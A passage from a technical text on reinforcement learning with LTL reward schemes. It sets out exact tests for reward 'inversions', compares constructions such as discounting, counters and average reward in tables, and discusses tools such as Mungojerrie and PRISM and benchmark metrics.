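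Expiry also brings back the delay inversion, with the same thresholds for μ as for γ, because each extra step multiplies the chance of reaching the goal in time by μ. Littman and colleagues call their specifications environment-independent because the designer can write the same formula for every environment, but the agent may still prefer the certain route on a small map and the gamble on a large one.

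Alur and colleagues object that GLTL has unclear semantics when one operator is nested inside another, as F is in GF g, the formula for a task that recurs. A designer who wants a patrol would have to decide what happens to the inner deadline after each visit before choosing the two survival probabilities.

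## Testing a reward scheme for the inversion

Most of the repairs so far have a parameter that must be high enough, and some stop working if the training software adds its own discount. A designer can check for both problems before training, because the environments that cause the inversion have only a few states and a short program can solve them exactly.

### From the code to an exact answer

1. Write down the reward as the code computes it. For each move in the product MDP, this means the payment and the factor that multiplies all later rewards. Include the learning library's default discount and what the library does at an episode's time limit. If it treats the limit as a real ending, after which the agent earns nothing, early rewards gain an extra advantage.
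2. Build the test environments below with these payments and factors, and solve for the policy with the highest expected return. If two actions tie, try both.
3. Compute the satisfaction probability of that policy, and the highest satisfaction probability of any policy. If the first is lower, the reward is wrong for that environment at those settings.
4. Repeat this for a range of parameter values, and note where the best policy changes.
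5. Only then train an agent, and compute the satisfaction probability of the policy it has learned.

If training comes first, a mistake in the reward can cancel a mistake in the learning, as in Hahn and colleagues' experiment on Example 2.

Four tests cover the failures described so far:

| Test | Right policy | Wrong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Late arrival | Ten-step corridor to the goal, probability 1 | Gamble that takes one step, probability 0.9 |
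| Infrequent visits | Two-step loop, probability 1 | Gamble on a cell that accepts at every step, probability 0.9 |
| Transient accepting visits | Immediate gamble, probability 0.90 | Ten cells labelled g, then a gamble, probability 0.85 |
| Wait/go | Go to the goal, probability 1 | Wait forever, probability 0 |

If the scheme has a penalty, it is worth running wait/go again with *go* failing one time in ten. Any penalty above 9 per step in the trap then makes the agent wait forever.

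### Every construction against the four tests

In the next table, "removed" means the right policy wins at every parameter setting. "Removed above a threshold" means it wins once a discount, penalty or window exceeds a threshold that depends on the environment. "Kept" means the wrong policy can still win however close the discounts are to one. The entries also cover longer corridors, longer loops and other probabilities.

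The one new row is for the scheme in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023), where the reward depends on how many accepting visits the run has already made.

| Construction | Late arrival | Infrequent visits | Transient visits | Wait/go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant discount | removed above a threshold | kept | removed above a threshold | removed |
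| Constant discount, penalty in the trap | removed above a threshold | removed above a threshold | removed above a threshold | removed |
| Constant discount, window automaton | removed above a threshold | removed above a threshold | removed above a threshold | removed |
| Average reward in accepting states | removed | kept | removed | removed |
| Average reward, memory of possible moves | removed | removed | removed | removed |
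| Visit discounting, no step discount | removed | removed | removed above a threshold | kept |
| Visit discounting, equal step discount | removed above a threshold | kept | removed above a threshold | removed |
| Two discounts, γ approaching one faster than γ_B | removed above a threshold | removed above a threshold | removed above a threshold | removed |
| Counter of accepting visits | removed above a threshold | removed above a threshold | removed above a threshold | removed |
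| Discounted LTL | removed above a threshold | removed above a threshold | removed above a threshold | removed |
| Satisfaction probability first, discounted return second | removed | removed | removed | removed |

Rewards from a single Rabin pair behave like the first row if the trap is not among the bad states, and like the second row if it is. They also need a fifth test, the two-by-two grid on which no single pair fits the certain policy. We left out Kazemi and colleagues' average-reward translation because its conditions exclude traps, and GLTL because its meaning for a recurring task is unclear. The average-reward rows assume that the learner breaks ties by relative value, which each step of waiting lowers.

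The row for visit discounting follows from the earlier calculations. The certain policy wins the first two tests whatever ζ is, and the right policy wins the third only if ζ is above 0.960. In the fourth, *wait* and *go* tie, so the agent may wait forever.

The row for two discounts shows why step 4 is useful. We set γ_B = 1−r and γ = 1−r², as Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai suggested, and subtracted the wrong policy's value from the right policy's in each test. In wait/go, the wrong policy waits once and then goes. A negative number means the wrong policy has the higher value.

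| r | γ_B | γ | Late arrival | Infrequent visits | Transient visits | Wait/go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.199 | −0.036 | −0.081 | 0.0384 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.013 | 0.017 | −0.047 | 0.0099 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.9991 | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.011 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.0001 |

The scheme passes all four tests for any r below about 0.040. Making r as small as possible is still a mistake, because the lead in the last column shrinks as r does.

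### Satisfaction probability without a reward

Step 3 needs a way to compute satisfaction probability without using γ, ζ or any reward. A model checker does this. Given a policy, it builds the Markov chain on the product and gives probability 1 to states in accepting closed sets and 0 to states in rejecting ones. For every other state, the probability is the average of its successors' probabilities, which gives a system of linear equations. To find the maximum over all policies, it first finds the sets in which the agent could stay and accept forever, then maximises the probability of reaching one.

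Hahn and colleagues give an example that is small enough to solve by hand. A gambler starts with 5 units, bets on fair coin tosses and wants to reach 7. She quits if her wealth falls to 1 more than once. The best strategy stakes 2 units at a wealth of 5, 3 units at 3, and 1 unit at 6. Writing x₅, x₃ and x₆ for the probabilities of success from those amounts,

- x₅ = 1/2 + x₃/2
- x₃ = x₆/2
- x₆ = 1/2 + x₅/2

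The solution is x₅ = 5/7, or about 0.714. If the gambler received a single reward of 1 on reaching 7, discounted by γ = 0.9 per bet, the same strategy would have an expected return of 0.595. A designer could not determine the probability of reaching 7 from the return alone.

### Mungojerrie

The example comes with Mungojerrie, a program that combines the reward schemes, the learning algorithms and a model checker. It can also solve for the best discounted return exactly, so a designer can run the whole procedure in it. After training, it builds the Markov chain of the learned policy and computes the satisfaction probability.

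A sample run in Hahn and colleagues' documentation shows why the comparison with the maximum matters. The run again uses the formula (FG x) ∨ (GF y), which some policy satisfies with probability 1. After 5,000 episodes of Q-learning, the learned policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.5, and after 5,000 more, with probability 1.

The benchmark for the frequency inversion is "riskReward", which is the same as Example 2. The scheme to test on it is "reward on accept", which is the constant-discount scheme when the automaton is Büchi. Hahn and colleagues include this scheme only for comparison, and according to the documentation it "may produce incorrect results". With p = 0.9 and the default discount of 0.99999, the exact solution is to gamble, so step 3 gives a probability of 0.9, while the maximum is 1.

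By default, the learning algorithm applies a discount of 0.99999 under every reward scheme, so even the end-state version of visit discounting discounts each step slightly. This has little effect at the default ζ of 0.99, where the certain two-step loop is worth 0.998 and the gamble 0.899. If the step discount were lowered to 0.99, the gamble would be worth more than the loop.

Another default can hide a stalled policy. When Mungojerrie checks a learned policy, it treats all actions within 1% of the best value as equal and mixes them at random. In wait/go, a random mixture of the two actions eventually leaves the start, so the satisfaction probability is 1. With the same value estimates, a program that always takes one action could wait forever. The designer should therefore check the policy with the tie-breaking rule that the finished system will use.

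### A reward that grows with the number of visits

Shao and Kwiatkowska add a counter n to the product. It starts at zero and rises by one at each accepting visit until it reaches a limit K. The reward has to meet this condition:

- At an accepting visit, the agent receives R_n, which is above zero and at most U, and all later rewards shrink by the factor 1−R_n.
- At any other step, it receives nothing, and later rewards shrink by γ.

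With K = 0 this is the two-discount scheme with γ_B = 1−U. The designer can vary R_n freely because R_n + (1−R_n)·1 = 1, so if γ is 1, a run that keeps visiting accepting states collects 1 in total however R_n varies between visits. Shao and Kwiatkowska prove that for a small enough U and a γ close enough to 1, every reward of this form has the right optimal policy.

In their experiments R_n is U·n/K, so rewards start small and grow with each visit. The first visit earns nothing, which strictly breaks their condition. By our calculation, this scheme helps with transient visits, as expected. In the third test, a failed run with ten accepting visits is worth 0.65 if every visit earns 0.1, but 0.37 if the reward rises linearly to 0.1 with K = 10. The largest U that gives the right ranking rises from 0.040 to 0.088.

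The same change makes infrequent visits harder to handle. While R_n is small, an ordinary step discounts later rewards almost as much as an accepting visit does, or even more. At U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a counter with K = 10 lowers the value of the certain two-step loop from 0.917 to 0.862, below the gamble's 0.891. So the settings from the experiments fail the second and third tests, although U = 0.05 and γ = 0.999 pass all four.

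Shao and Kwiatkowska also offer a rule for choosing the parameters, which the earlier papers lacked. Let C be the expected number of accepting visits before failure, N the expected number of steps between visits in a successful run's final loop, and D the expected number of non-accepting steps before that loop. The rule is

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + D).

They call this sufficient, but in their appendix they also assume that the best policy's satisfaction probability exceeds the next best by about 0.5. In the third test the gap is 0.05. The rule gives U = 0.1, and the wrong policy scores slightly higher, 0.906 to 0.900, before the time discount that both share.

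If C and D are unknown, the suggested upper bound is the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability, but this can be too low. For example, consider a row of ten cells labelled g with a trap at the end. Each step moves the agent forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends it back to the first cell. The agent falls into the trap only after ten successful moves in a row, which takes 2,046 steps on average, and nearly all of these are accepting visits. The suggested bound for these 11 states is only 11/0.5 = 22.

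### Experiments scored with a model checker

Shao and Kwiatkowska's experiments are a good model for step 5. Every 10,000 training steps, the program wrote out the current policy as a Markov chain, and the model checker PRISM computed the policy's exact satisfaction probability. They averaged 100 runs for each method. Their own methods used the counter, an extra update, or both. The extra update treats each observed move as if it had happened in every state of the automaton, so the agent learns more from the same experience.

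In the first environment, the agent can follow a row of nine cells labelled a to a dead end, or it can try a gate that leads to a permanent a cell with probability 0.8 and to a forbidden cell otherwise. The counter sped up learning. Our calculation suggests this is because the correct route, through the gate, is worth about 0.4 more than the dead end with the counter, but only about 0.1 more under the two-discount scheme with the same U and γ. Training failed at U = 0.5, where the dead end is worth about 0.85 and the correct route about 0.7. It also failed at γ = 0.9.

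Hasanbeig and colleagues' method did not converge in this environment, which Shao and Kwiatkowska attribute to its lack of guarantees. But with a constant discount of γ = 0.99, the right route has a normalised value of about 0.7 and the dead end less than 0.1. Since the reward ranks the right route higher, this looks like a failure to learn rather than a ranking inversion. Solving the reward exactly makes it possible to distinguish the two.

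The second environment is an 8×8 frozen lake where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The agent must keep returning to one of two camps and never fall into a hole. The two methods with the extra update found the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while the three older methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. The third environment is an office with icy patches and two possible patrols. There, the counter alone took 96.8 seconds to converge, the extra update alone took 70.2, and the two together took 27.5.

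The agents kept one value estimate for each pair of cell and automaton state, shared by all counter values. Shao and Kwiatkowska argue that this is safe because the best policy does not depend on the counter. But the same pair can have different values at different counts, and the shared estimate mixes them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* restates the method and states explicitly that the guarantee requires finitely many states and actions. In a continuous space a run may never settle into a closed set, so finite exploration cannot ensure anything about infinite runs.

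### What return curves and finite episodes cannot show

Most papers plot the average return during training. In the two-loop example at γ = 0.95, the return rises from 9.7 to 17.1 as the agent switches from the certain loop to the risky one, while the satisfaction probability falls from 1 to 0.9. The return curve therefore looks like successful learning even though the policy has become less likely to satisfy the goal.

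Counting failures in test episodes is better, but it can still miss risks. If 100 episodes pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. A recurring risk is harder to detect. A policy with a 1% chance of failure at every step completes 74% of 30-step episodes without failing, and one with a 0.01% chance completes 90% of 1,000-step episodes. Both policies have a satisfaction probability of zero.

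Exact model checking is usually infeasible in large environments, so a designer may have to rely on episodes alone. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, Işik and colleagues (2026) compare five methods for learning to follow many LTL formulas, using 19 variants of robot and grid environments. For tasks that can be completed in finite time, they report success, speed and the rate of safety violations separately, and measure speed by counting steps only in successful runs.

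On a grid of letters, with tasks like those used in training, the separate columns disagree about which method is best:

| Method | Success rate | Violation rate | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 | 0.13 | 6.5 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 | 0.03 | 7.3 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 | 0.08 | 13.6 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.00 | 6.8 |

LTL2Action is the fastest and fails most often. At γ = 0.94, a single discounted score would also rank DeepLTL above RAD-embeddings, although RAD-embeddings succeeds more often. If every successful run took the average number of steps, DeepLTL would score about 0.53 and RAD-embeddings about 0.39.

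Guo and colleagues report no success rate for tasks that never end, because no finite run can prove success. They instead report the violation rate and the average number of accepting visits on runs without a violation. This average rises with the frequency of visits, as reward does under the constant-discount scheme. When a robot arm had to settle in one region and avoid others, GCRL-LTL averaged 1.88 accepting visits with a violation rate of 0.18, while GenZ-LTL averaged 1.00 with a violation rate of 0.00. The violation rate can't replace a success rate either, because an agent that stands still in a safe place never violates the safety condition but never does the task.
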